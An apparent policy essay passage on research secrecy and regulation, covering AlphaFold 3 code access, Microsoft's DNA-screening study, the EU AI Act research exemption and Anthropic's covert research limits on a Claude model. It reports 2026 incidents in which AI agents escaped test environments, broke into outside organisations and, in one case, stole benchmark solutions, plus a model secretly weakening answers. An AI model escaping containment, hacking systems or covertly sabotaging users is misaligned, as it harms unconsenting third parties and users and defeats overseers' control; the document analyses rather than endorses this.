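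A better defence of Nature is that companies might otherwise keep such advances to themselves. Some readers of Retraction Watch said they would accept limits on code for that reason. But DeepMind's vice-president for research, Pushmeet Kohli, soon gave way and promised a version for academic use within six months, which the company released in November. Nature could probably have obtained the same promise before it published the paper.

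Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) announced the release of AlphaFold 3's code and weights in *Addendum*, published in Nature. Anyone may download the code for non-commercial use, but only academics can obtain the weights, and only on request. The code runs the trained model but does not train a new one, so other scientists can examine AlphaFold 3 closely but can't repeat its training using the release. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* describes an open alternative that another group released in October 2025, almost a year and a half after the original AlphaFold 3 paper.

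The website did let scientists measure how accurate AlphaFold 3's predictions were, though they usually need the model itself to learn why a prediction fails. The bioinformatician Arne Elofsson, who had endorsed the protest letter, tested AlphaFold 3 in a 2024 contest, when only the website was available, and reported the results in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*. Contestants predict protein structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published, so the developers can't have trained on the answers.

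### Microsoft's study of DNA screening

Companies that make DNA to order use software to detect dangerous requests. In October 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann found that freely available AI tools could redesign a toxic protein so that major suppliers' software no longer recognised it. They told the suppliers privately, as security researchers do when they discover a software flaw. The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) reports that a government biosecurity adviser had seen the two researchers' draft and told them that they probably should not distribute it.

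The suppliers made their first repairs within a week or two. Microsoft and its partners then repeated the test with 72 proteins of concern to see whether the repairs worked more generally. According to Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*, the team worked discreetly for ten months, then sent a patch to suppliers around the world. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), published in Science in October 2025, reported that the patches greatly improved detection of the redesigned proteins most likely to keep their original function. The Tech, MIT's student newspaper, adds that the patched software caught almost all the potentially hazardous designs. Nobody made the proteins in a laboratory, so it is unknown how many would have been toxic.

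The repairs explain only part of the two-year delay. Wittmann said on a Microsoft Research podcast that the team wrote the paper within a month and expanded it within two. It then spent at least a year and a half deciding what to include and how to release it. Some advisers wanted full openness, and others warned that the details could help an attacker. James Diggans of the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience, a co-author, told a workshop that the most cautious advisers tended to have the most influence, because authors remove information until everyone is satisfied (National Academies, *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research*, 2025).

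Science's reviewers, by contrast, asked for sensitive details that the authors had withheld, and The Tech reports that the journal rejected the first version as too vague to reproduce. The published paper included much more than the December 2024 preprint. The authors sorted the remaining data and code into three tiers, by how much they could help someone do harm, and gave them to the non-profit International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS). This was the first time Science had accepted a tiered system.

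Under this arrangement, called managed access, a gatekeeper lets approved people use material that the public can't download. Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and why they want the material, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS said in the podcast that most applicants with a recognisable institution and a reason should get access. IBBIS gives rejected applicants its reasons, which they can contest. Horvitz gave IBBIS an endowment so that the system can continue after the project ends.

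Microsoft doesn't sell DNA, and hiding the data gave it no obvious lead over a competitor. But it has an interest in how governments respond to the findings, since stricter DNA screening would affect its business much less than restrictions on AI tools would. Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) calls for stronger screening and says this "does not regulate ideas or restrict legitimate research". It is right to separate the two, because ordering DNA is conduct, unlike publishing a paper, which is expression. Still, Wittmann himself warned in the podcast against relying on screening alone.

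### Telling safety reasons from commercial ones

The three sets of authors made different things available:

| Paper | What the authors withheld | Who could get it | What other scientists could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborations Pharmaceuticals (2022) | Details of the method | The journal's reviewers | Whether the argument was plausible, but not the result |
| AlphaFold 3 (2024) | Code and weights | Nobody outside at first; from November 2024, anyone for the code and academics for the weights | A limited number of predictions at first; later, the trained model |
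| Microsoft (2025) | The most sensitive data and code | Applicants whom IBBIS approves | The published results, and the withheld material if approved |

A company can have both safety and commercial reasons for secrecy. Editors can't know its motives, but they can ask whether a restriction fits the danger. DeepMind gives AlphaFold 3's weights to academics, but not for commercial work. A vaccine manufacturer with strict security is no more likely to build a weapon than a university laboratory, so these terms make little sense as a biosecurity measure, though they suit a company whose sister firm designs drugs. IBBIS asks applicants about their purpose, which is much more relevant to misuse.

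Confidential review is probably the best test of whether a company is withholding details for safety or for competitive reasons. Details that would be dangerous to publish are seldom dangerous to share with one reviewer the editor trusts, and the details of the 2022 paper were shared on that basis. A company worried about competition has more reason to refuse, because the reviewer may work with a rival. When Dunbrack asked for AlphaFold 3's code, Nature's editors could have asked DeepMind whether it was worried about safety or competition. DeepMind had consulted biosecurity experts before the release, so it should have been able to answer.

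Researchers who withhold material for safety reasons should also give some account of when those reasons will end. Microsoft's team did not publicize the flaw until suppliers could repair it, and the suppliers knew when that had happened. Nobody explained what danger from AlphaFold 3 would pass within six months. When a danger will last, the researchers should be able to say what publication would add to information that is already public. Alexanian said this comparison allowed the Microsoft team to publish more of its material.

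Journals could therefore ask authors to give a separate reason for each item they withhold, and have someone without a stake in the company assess any claim about safety. If the reason was commercial, the editor could publish the paper on condition that the company released the item by a fixed date. DeepMind made a similar promise, but Kohli announced it on social media after publication, when Nature had little leverage left.

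### Journal and funder rules in 2025 and 2026

Editors have few shared rules to apply. Diggans told the workshop that scientists need "more formal norms" about which information is truly hazardous. Participants looked for criteria in a US government policy on dual-use research and dangerous pathogens, but the government had already rescinded it.

Stricter journals would solve only part of the problem. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist, argued in the same National Academies proceedings that the publication stage is far too late to make security decisions, and that authors may try one journal after another until one accepts their paper. Anthony Gitter, a computational biologist who had also signed the letter to Nature, added that many developers of biological AI skip journals and post their models online. He wanted openness to be the default, with controls only for very specific needs.

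Funders can act earlier because they see a project before it starts. Signatories of the Bio Funders Compact, which began in 2024, review the biosecurity of proposals before funding them. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) advises funders to offer cheap computing to developers who control access properly. It sorts tools into four levels of risk and would make only the lowest level fully available to everyone. The advice has no legal force, but funders who followed it would help university groups pay for managed access, a cost Microsoft could cover itself.

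Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, want governments and funders to restrict a narrow set of pathogen data that could make AI models more dangerous, and to leave almost all other biological data open. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises a problem with such restrictions. In January 2020 vaccine developers began work within days of seeing the new virus's genome, so even a short approval process could have caused a harmful delay. An exemption for emergencies might help, but officials would have to grant it before they knew how serious the outbreak was.

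The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, proposed its own rule on controlled data in December 2025. The draft covers data about study participants, not hazardous findings. FABBS (2026), a federation of scientific societies in psychology and neuroscience, complained that the draft treated all types of data alike and applied national security standards to datasets that rarely need them. The federation asked for requirements tiered by risk. A blanket rule for biological AI would draw the same complaint, since most such tools pose little danger.

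### Managed access and openness to checking

Whether managed access lets others check a result depends partly on which components the gatekeeper provides. Carter and Butchello explain that the code may be enough to judge a developer's technical contribution. A group that also has the training data and enough computers can build an equivalent model. People who have the weights and code can run the finished model, but they can also remove its safeguards, as researchers did with Llama 2. Querying the model on the developer's own computers avoids that risk. If the developer permits enough queries, scientists can measure the model's accuracy, but they can't rule out benchmark contamination.

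It seems too strict to say that managed access to hazardous findings fails the condition of openness just because someone without an institution may never get in. Mistakes come to light when competent critics whom the authors did not choose can examine the work, and that does not require giving everyone access. It matters more who can turn critics away. DeepMind decides at its own discretion who receives AlphaFold 3's weights, so the company still chooses who may check the model most closely. Microsoft gave its own access decisions to IBBIS, which has to explain its refusals.

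IBBIS has some ties to the project, though. Alexanian, its technical lead, is the second author of the Science paper, and Horvitz, who led the project, endowed the access scheme. A scientist who suspected that the patches worked less well than reported would be asking an organisation with a stake in the answer for access. IBBIS could reduce this problem by keeping the paper's authors out of access decisions and publishing how many requests it receives and refuses. With those safeguards, the scheme would come close to meeting the condition.

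Even then, a critic who found a mistake might be unable to publish the data that proved it. Other readers would have to trust either the authors or the critic, unless they applied for access themselves. Journals could ask a second approved group to repeat any disputed analysis and publish its conclusion, so readers could rely on more than one team's word without the sensitive material being released widely.

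## The EU's research exemption and AI agents that escaped testing

Journal editors can set conditions only when a company wants to publish, but the European Union's AI Act applies whether or not it does. The Act's drafters exempted much of the research that comes before a product, and they cited the freedom of science as one reason. Legislators included the exemption from the start, for company laboratories as well as universities, whereas companies and professors in California had to lobby for room to do research.

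The exemption was first seriously tested in 2026, when AI agents escaped test environments at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and entered other organisations' computer systems. AI agents are models that can use software tools and carry out long tasks on their own. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has to decide whether the exemption for testing still applies when a test goes wrong.

### Articles 2(6) and 2(8)

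The AI Act works much like a product safety law. Most of its duties begin when a developer places a model or system on the EU market, which means first supplying it there as part of a business, even for free. For AI systems, duties can also begin when the developer puts the system into service, by supplying it to someone for first use or by starting to use it in the EU for its intended purpose. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before these events. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", along with their output.

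Article 2(8) exempts an activity, and the exemption ends when the product goes on sale. Article 2(6) exempts the model itself, so a university group that builds and uses a model only to study how neural networks store facts can rely on the exemption indefinitely.

Recital 25 of the Act's preamble, reproduced in the AI Act Explorer, gives the reasons for the exemption. It states that the Act should support innovation, respect the freedom of science and avoid undermining research and development. Article 13 of the EU Charter already protected the freedom of science. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital creates no rights by itself.

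The word "sole" makes Article 2(6) narrow. The University of Girona tells its researchers in *Artificial intelligence applied to university research and Investigation* that both the development and the use of a tool must serve only research, so tools already on the market do not qualify. According to *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, an article on a health management site, a system that scientists develop and use only in a laboratory is exempt, but a diagnostic system in routine patient care is not, nor is a commercial tool that a hospital uses only for research. The Act does not specify whether the purpose must have been scientific from the beginning, so it is unclear whether the exemption covers a system that developers build for practical use and later devote entirely to research.

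The Act does not define scientific research either. In *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, borrows a definition from REACH, the EU's chemicals law. REACH distinguishes scientific research, done under controlled conditions and on a laboratory scale, from research aimed at a product. Apollo suggests that a model built to simulate how a fruit fly walks and flies would count as scientific, as would one built only to study how models work inside. It accepts that the Commission might also include very large projects comparable to the particle accelerator at CERN. The comparison with chemicals is helpful but not binding, and size is a poor guide in AI because a purely scientific study of a frontier model may need enormous computing power.

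### Unfinished products and real-world tests

A company developing a chatbot for sale cannot use Article 2(6), but Article 2(8) exempts its work until release, and Recital 25 expressly includes "product-oriented" research. This exemption makes practical sense because a developer cannot write instructions or document accuracy for a system that does not exist yet, and many prototypes never leave the laboratory. Developers also do much of their safety testing at this stage, so a law that made experiments slow and expensive might leave them knowing less about their own models.

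These reasons have little to do with academic freedom. A company laboratory can meet none of the four conditions for academic freedom and still rely on Article 2(8). The exemption for product development is best understood as industrial policy, although it appears in the same recital as the freedom of science. Legislators were entitled to adopt that policy, and they could narrow it without taking away any traditional scholarly freedom.

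Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, where mistakes can hurt people outside the laboratory. A hospital might, for example, try an unfinished system that ranks emergency patients in the wrong order. According to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, the developer of a high-risk system, such as one used in medicine or hiring, must submit a test plan to a public authority. If the authority does not respond within 30 days, the plan counts as approved. Tests can last up to six months and be extended once for up to another six. Participants must give informed consent, the test must not harm them, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the results. University researchers who experiment on people work under similar rules.

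The Act's rules on real-world testing are a poor fit for an escaped agent, even though another company's servers are part of the real world. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, meant to gather data and check that the system meets the legal requirements. Nobody at OpenAI intended its agents to break into another company. The drafters provided for developers who deliberately take a test outside the laboratory, but apparently did not consider that a system might get out during a test without its developer intending it.

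### Regulatory arbitrage

Liane Colonna, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, saw a different problem while the Act was still a proposal. According to the abstract in Aalborg University's *The AI Act's Research Exemption* (2023), Colonna argued that the drafters had failed to recognise how complex research has become, with many disciplines and public and private bodies working on the same project. In the paper's title, Colonna asks whether the exemption is a mechanism for regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging one's affairs so that a lighter rule applies.

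Suppose a company pays a university hospital to develop a model that detects tumours. The professors want to publish, the company wants a product, and both describe the project as science. The "sole purpose" test should exclude this model from the Article 2(6) exemption, because one partner has a commercial aim. But a regulator would have to show what the partners intended, and Article 2(8) protects them anyway until the product goes on sale. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), which catalogues ways for companies to escape the Act's duties, uses the term "avoision" for conduct that defeats a law's purpose without clearly breaking it. Calling a commercial project scientific for as long as possible would be a good example.

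Other scholars worry that the exemptions protect too little. Pietro Giovanni Bizzaro and Maurizio Napolitano of the Bruno Kessler Foundation, an Italian research institute, think the Act relies on an outdated distinction between commercial and non-commercial research. In *Balancing Innovation and Regulation* (2025), they compare the Act to the research provisions in the EU's data protection law, which were meant to help scientists but often gave them more paperwork. They expect small institutions without compliance staff to suffer most. Their complaint is compatible with Colonna's, since vague rules favour those who can afford the best lawyers.

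Academics are most exposed to the AI Act when they publish. Wernick and Meding (2025), in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, warn that the Act can cover researchers who assume it applies only to companies. A scientist who releases a model along with a paper may be placing it on the market, depending on the circumstances. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, a 2026 position paper, argues that the exemptions can conflict with what the major AI conferences expect. These conferences encourage authors to share code and models so that others can check the results, but sharing them may end the exemption.

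This danger is easy to exaggerate, because the Act relaxes many duties for open-source releases, and most academic models are neither high-risk nor powerful enough to fall under its strictest rules. Still, the Act creates a bad incentive, because a researcher who lets others check a model has more reason to worry about the Act than a company that keeps its model secret.

### When a company uses its own unreleased model

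A company can make extensive use of a model without selling it. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did, and AI companies use internal models to help build newer ones. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum for Apollo, considers whether the research exemption still applies to models used this way. Unlike California's SB 53, the Act does not expressly mention internal use, and Pistillo treats the question as open. But he concludes that the Act most plausibly applies once a company starts using a system, even if no customer sees it.

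Pistillo's simplest argument rests on the definition of putting into service, which includes supplying a system for the developer's "own use in the Union". If an American company gives an unreleased coding agent to its engineers in Dublin, then on his reading it has put the agent into service. If only its engineers in California use the agent but they send its work to Dublin, the Act might still apply, because it covers foreign systems whose output people use in the EU. A company that kept both the agent and its output out of Europe would probably escape these provisions.

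The main objection is that the Act treats models and systems differently. Duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, begin only when the developer places the model on the market. The definition of these models excludes any used for research or prototyping before that point. Under Recital 97, the duties also do not apply when a company uses its own model purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

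Pistillo replies that AI companies seldom use a model by itself. They connect it to tools and give it permissions, which makes the combination a system. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act* similarly says that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as an AI system. Recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market once its developer has built it into a system and put that system into service. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 also list a model used for internal processes as an example of placing on the market.

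This reply works well for an agent that writes the code of a commercial model, because that work is arguably essential to a product, but less well for one that only sorts the company's invoices. A company also could not easily call its coding agent a scientific instrument under Article 2(6), since the agent helps to build something for sale. If judges accepted Pistillo's reading, a company could experiment freely on a new model but would lose the exemption when staff began to rely on the model for their ordinary work. That seems a reasonable limit, because by then the company is already profiting from the model.

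### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had left the test environment during a security evaluation and broken into Hugging Face, the American company that hosts open models. Tech Policy Press's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* reports that OpenAI called this an unprecedented security incident and that two of its models were involved. Küsters writes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that an unreleased model broke in to get the solutions to a benchmark.

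Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 18 September Google announced that, during a cybersecurity test, a Gemini model had treated three companies' systems as part of the exercise and entered them. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes both cases and an earlier one from May, in which OpenAI's models left a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The incidents strengthened calls to slow AI development.

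These tests had a legitimate purpose. A laboratory can hardly find out whether a model can attack computers without letting it try, and the answer is useful to everyone who defends a network. If regulation stopped companies from running such tests, they would release models without knowing what the models could do. But Hugging Face and the other organisations had not agreed to take part, and an experiment's scientific value is no longer much of a defence once it reaches people who didn't consent.

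### Does the exemption survive an escape?

Several European lawyers think the AI Act did not apply to the incidents. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that it "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as adding that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent as put into service because it escaped. The Act's definition supports this, since putting a system into service means supplying it for its intended purpose, and an escape is neither a supply nor intended.

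Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy, a German think tank, reaches a similar conclusion about reporting. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the most capable ones, to report serious incidents. Küsters reads this duty as covering only models already on the market. The OpenAI model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal, so the most consequential AI security incident so far probably fell outside the reporting rules. Küsters considers this a serious gap and wants the Commission to close it.

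The Commission has given two answers that do not quite match. It told Soares that developers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with the main training run. But an unnamed Commission official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." The official argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers there. Euronews reports that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

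The wording of the Act gives little support to the official's position, although the position is attractive because it leaves successful experiments alone and concentrates on harm to others. The duties depend on whether a developer has placed a model on the market, and nothing in Article 2(8) gives harm to the market the same effect. The Commission's own *Scope and objectives* page states publicly that research before release is not subject to the Act, and a company could quote that page in court.

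The argument that the duties cover a model's whole lifecycle has better support. Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. Developers could hardly address the risks from development if the duty began only at release, when development is largely over. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting these duties that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, also covers development before release. Signatories promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable.

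Pistillo points out a limit to this argument, however. A developer's duties before release apply only if the Act covers the model. If a company tests a model in June and sells it in November, the Commission can reasonably ask whether the company managed the risks in June. But if the company never releases the model, the Act may not cover it, in which case those duties would not apply to the June testing.

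The Commission can partly avoid this difficulty. Its guidelines treat everything a developer builds from one large training run as the same model. On this view, a company that sells one version and tests a stronger version from the same run has already placed the model on the market. Whether this applies to the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face depends on how OpenAI trained it, so the Commission has good reason to ask OpenAI about the training. The guidelines are only the Commission's interpretation, and the EU's Court of Justice could reject it.

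Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the Commission's powers apply to models still in testing, which is probably the fairest description of the law. The lawyers have the better argument if a company never sells any version of a model, but the Commission has a respectable one if the model is on its way to market. The reports quote outside experts arguing for the exemption, but they don't quote OpenAI or Anthropic doing so.

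### One test in three laboratories

Suppose a laboratory tests whether an AI agent can break into a practice network its engineers built, and the agent escapes and copies files from a software company in Lyon. The legal position depends on who runs the test and which model is being tested.

If a university trains its own model for the study and uses it for nothing else, Article 2(6) exempts the model. The accident probably doesn't change this, because the exemption depends on the model's purpose, which hasn't changed. Even without the exemption, the university would have few duties under the Act. The Act presumes systemic risk only above 10<sup>25</sup> training operations, which hardly any university could afford. The researchers would more likely use a commercial model, which remains subject to the Act, but the main duties belong to the company that sells it, not the university.

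If a company runs the same test on an unreleased model that it plans to sell, Article 2(6) does not exempt the test, because the purpose is partly commercial. Article 2(8) exempts it as long as the agent stays in the practice network. Once the agent reaches Lyon, Scannell would say that the exemption still applies, since the company has not supplied the model to anyone. The Commission official would say that the Act now applies. Two other facts might make this dispute irrelevant. The company's engineers in Dublin may already use the model for their daily work, in which case Pistillo would say that the exemption ended before the test began. Or the company may already sell another version from the same training run.

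If the company tests a model that is already on sale in the EU, Article 2(8) no longer applies. The company may still run the test, but if the model poses systemic risk, the Act requires the company to look for dangerous abilities, manage the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. There could still be an argument over whether the copied files make the incident serious enough to report. The Act's definition includes serious harm to property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

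The company in Lyon loses the same files in each case, but its protection under the Act depends mainly on whether somebody has started selling the model. An AI developer's unreleased model is often more capable, and therefore more dangerous, than the one it sells. The result is also odd for academic freedom, because a university team that publishes its methods and a company that publishes nothing can both run the test without duties under the Act, but the university team risks losing its exemption if it releases its model for others to check.

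### The Commission's inquiries up to December 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that only 36 staff worked in the unit of the Commission's AI Office that evaluates models.

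By late September the Commission had sent developers of advanced models its first formal requests for information, covering security, independent testing and the monitoring of models after release. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told the Act's panel of independent scientists that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. This question shows that the Commission considers some activity inside laboratories to be within its reach.

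On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission also believes that OpenAI should have reported the RubyGems incident in May under the Act, and has acknowledged that the company did not. If Küsters is right about Article 55, OpenAI may have had no duty to report it.

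Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them in December or, if delayed, in January (summarised in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). People familiar with the matter said that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, which is the argument about the whole lifecycle. They also said that the Commission wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected EU-based organisations. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The reported plans do not include Google, although its incident was similar.

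Even if the Commission wins the argument about testing, it may have trouble fining OpenAI for the break-in at Hugging Face because of when it happened. OpenAI already had duties under the Act, but its agents broke in before the rules on fines took effect on 2 August. The company could argue that nobody may impose a penalty that did not exist at the time. The Commission could more easily penalise a failure that continued after that date, such as leaving test environments insecure or not filing a required report.

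### Rules for the laboratory itself

Companies remain subject to other laws whatever happens to the AI Act. Recital 25 requires exempt research to follow recognised ethical standards and the rest of EU law, and data protection rules apply to a laboratory that copies people's files by accident. In the United States, a legal non-profit has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in under California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. Criminal hacking laws are harder to apply because they usually require intent, and the developers did not want the agents to attack anyone.

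Civil liability has a similar weakness. Gori notes that under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against the company's will. He doubts that "I didn't want this to happen" should be enough, and asks whether regulators should look at what the company did to prevent it. The EU had planned a separate directive on liability for AI but withdrew the proposal. The break-ins have revived interest in it, as Jahangir (2026) discusses in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* with Brando Benifei, the member who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act. Benifei told Soares that he wants clearer rules and fines that deter irresponsible companies, but no ban on research.

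European law already contains a model for such rules. Since 1990 the EU has regulated laboratory work with genetically modified micro-organisms, whether or not anyone plans to sell the result. Universities and companies must assess the risk, use containment that matches it, notify an authority and report accidents. Biologists working under these rules have remained free to choose their questions and publish their answers. The Commission itself made the comparison with an escaped virus, so it could hardly object to similar rules for AI. Küsters gives another example from aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as ordinary ones.

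A containment rule for AI could be narrow, applying only to tests in which a highly capable agent tries to attack computers or evade control. It might require the laboratory to isolate and monitor the test and report any escape within days. Because the rule would govern only how tests are run, a laboratory could still test whatever it liked and publish what it found. The rule would also have to cover models that a company never intends to sell, so legislators would need to amend Article 2(8) rather than leave the Commission to argue that an escaped agent has entered the market.

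## Anthropic's limits on outside research with Claude Fable 5

SB 53 and the EU's AI Act set rules for how companies test their models and report on them, but leave companies largely free to decide what outside scientists may do with those models. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then the most capable model open to the public, and used this freedom to limit the model's use in building other language models. AI researchers outside the company accused it of obstructing science.

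### A limit that users could not see

Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that Anthropic offers only to vetted partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that Anthropic had let only a handful of organisations use such a model less than three months earlier, because it thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. Anthropic said in its launch post that Fable 5 would pass some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notify the user. These were requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and attempts at distillation (training a new model on a stronger model's answers).

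The launch post did not mention a fourth limit. Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that critics found it in the 319-page system card, which describes the model's safety tests. If a user asked for help developing a frontier language model, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would weaken the answer without telling the user. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published in Interconnects by the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert, preserves the original wording. Anthropic's methods included rewriting the user's prompt, steering the model's internal calculations, and adding a small set of retrained parameters. The limit covered such work as building the software for a model's first and largest stage of training, spreading that training across many machines, and designing AI chips.

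Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations, according to a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Traffic is a poor measure of the effect on science because few of a chatbot's users do AI research. A limit that stopped every vaccine researcher from using the model might affect an equally small share of traffic.

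Anthropic cited its February 2026 risk report to explain the limits. In the report, the company worried that its work might help other developers build equally dangerous models without equally good safeguards. It also acknowledged that it was not obvious whether faster AI development raises or lowers overall risk. Faster development leaves less time for safety research and regulation, but it might also preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states.

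Within two days Anthropic apologised and promised to make the limit visible. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces the company's explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time to achieve. An invisible safeguard can be narrower and block fewer harmless requests, and Anthropic had wanted to release the model quickly. The visible limit that critics won would therefore block more harmless requests, at least for a while.

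According to the revised text of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a flagged request in Anthropic's apps now goes to an Opus model, and the user sees a notice. Programmers who connect their own software to Fable 5 instead receive a refusal with a reason, and can arrange for another model to take over.

Anthropic no longer kept the restriction secret, but it had not removed it. In November 2026 its developer documentation, *Refusals and fallback*, still listed help with competing models as a reason for refusal and warned that harmless machine learning work can trigger such a refusal. Anthropic charges customers for these refusals even if the model has produced nothing. It says the charge discourages large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards and that false alarms in this category are few, but the documentation gives no error rate that an outsider could check.

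### What the researchers objected to

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, accepted the limits on hacking and bioweapons but objected to the one on competing models. He pointed out that Anthropic, like everyone else in AI, had benefited from open research, above all from the transformer paper, which his former team had published freely. He asked readers to imagine Microsoft forbidding customers to write competing software with its tools, or Google forbidding people to use its search engine to develop a rival.

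Ng is right that Anthropic benefited from open research, but Google attached no conditions when it published the transformer. Terms restricting competitors are also more common than his examples suggest. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all long forbidden customers to use their models to develop competing ones. In June Anthropic went further and built the ban into the model, which also affected people who did not intend to compete.

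Lambert called the company "anti-science" in a post that Goldman quotes. In his longer article, he accepted that Anthropic was within its power to restrict cybersecurity and biology openly, but objected that he could no longer trust the best available model in his own field. When Anthropic made the limit visible, he praised the quick change but wrote that it did not fully restore trust. Will Brown of Prime Intellect, a company that also trains open models, felt that Anthropic was telling the public "we don't trust anybody else to do AI research", according to The Next Web (2026). Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that critics also feared for academic research.

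The secrecy would have done the most damage to science, because it could spoil an experiment without the experimenter knowing. Suppose a professor gives Fable 5 a hundred programming tasks, twenty of them about training infrastructure, and the unrestricted model would solve 80 percent of each kind. If the hidden limit cut its success on those twenty tasks to 30 percent, the professor would measure 70 percent overall instead of 80 and publish a false result. A safety researcher testing whether the model could speed up AI development would be misled even more, since the limit weakened that ability.

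When limits on a model are visible, test reports can record their effect. On Terminal-Bench, a test of programming tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88 percent and Fable 5 scored 84.3 percent. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 handed over to Opus 4.8 in about a fifth of the runs, which is a likely reason for the gap. Only Anthropic and its partners can test the model with the safeguards off, so everyone else can measure only what the safeguards let through.

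Anthropic's own system card lists "undermining R&D within other high-resource AI developers" among the ways a misaligned model could do harm. The hidden limit would have had Fable 5 do something similar on Anthropic's behalf. The company could reply that it disclosed the policy in the card and that the model was following its instructions, but a user who received a weakened answer could not have told whether the cause was Anthropic's policy or a misaligned model.

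Jeremy Howard of fast.ai objected that Anthropic lets its own staff use its best model for frontier research while hindering others, which puts the leading company further ahead. His objection applies to the visible limit too. The system card confirms that Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5 extensively before its release. But Anthropic concluded that the model was not close to replacing its researchers and had not doubled the pace of the company's progress. The advantage in June was therefore probably modest, though Howard's objection will become more serious as models get better at research.

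### Safety limits and limits on competitors

Anthropic justified the limit on model development as a safety measure, but its documents often describe it in commercial terms. The developer documentation defines the cybersecurity and biology categories by the harm a request could enable, but it defines the model development category by the help a request could give to competing models, "which is restricted under Anthropic's commercial terms". A heading in the system card calls the original version of the limit "competitive use safeguards".

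Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was entitled to impose the limit for either competitive or safety reasons, and that only the secrecy was a serious mistake. That is a reasonable view of what a business may do. But the reason still matters, because a company that cites safety is asking for deference that people don't usually give a business protecting its market.

One way to separate the motives is to look at who can get an exemption. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the successor it released in September, describes a verification programme that gives vetted life scientists a less restricted model, and says Anthropic plans the same for cybersecurity. The company had narrowed its biology limits in August, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* promised professional biologists more access. Its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* mentions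 plans to expand access for biology and cyberdefence, but no similar plans for AI research.

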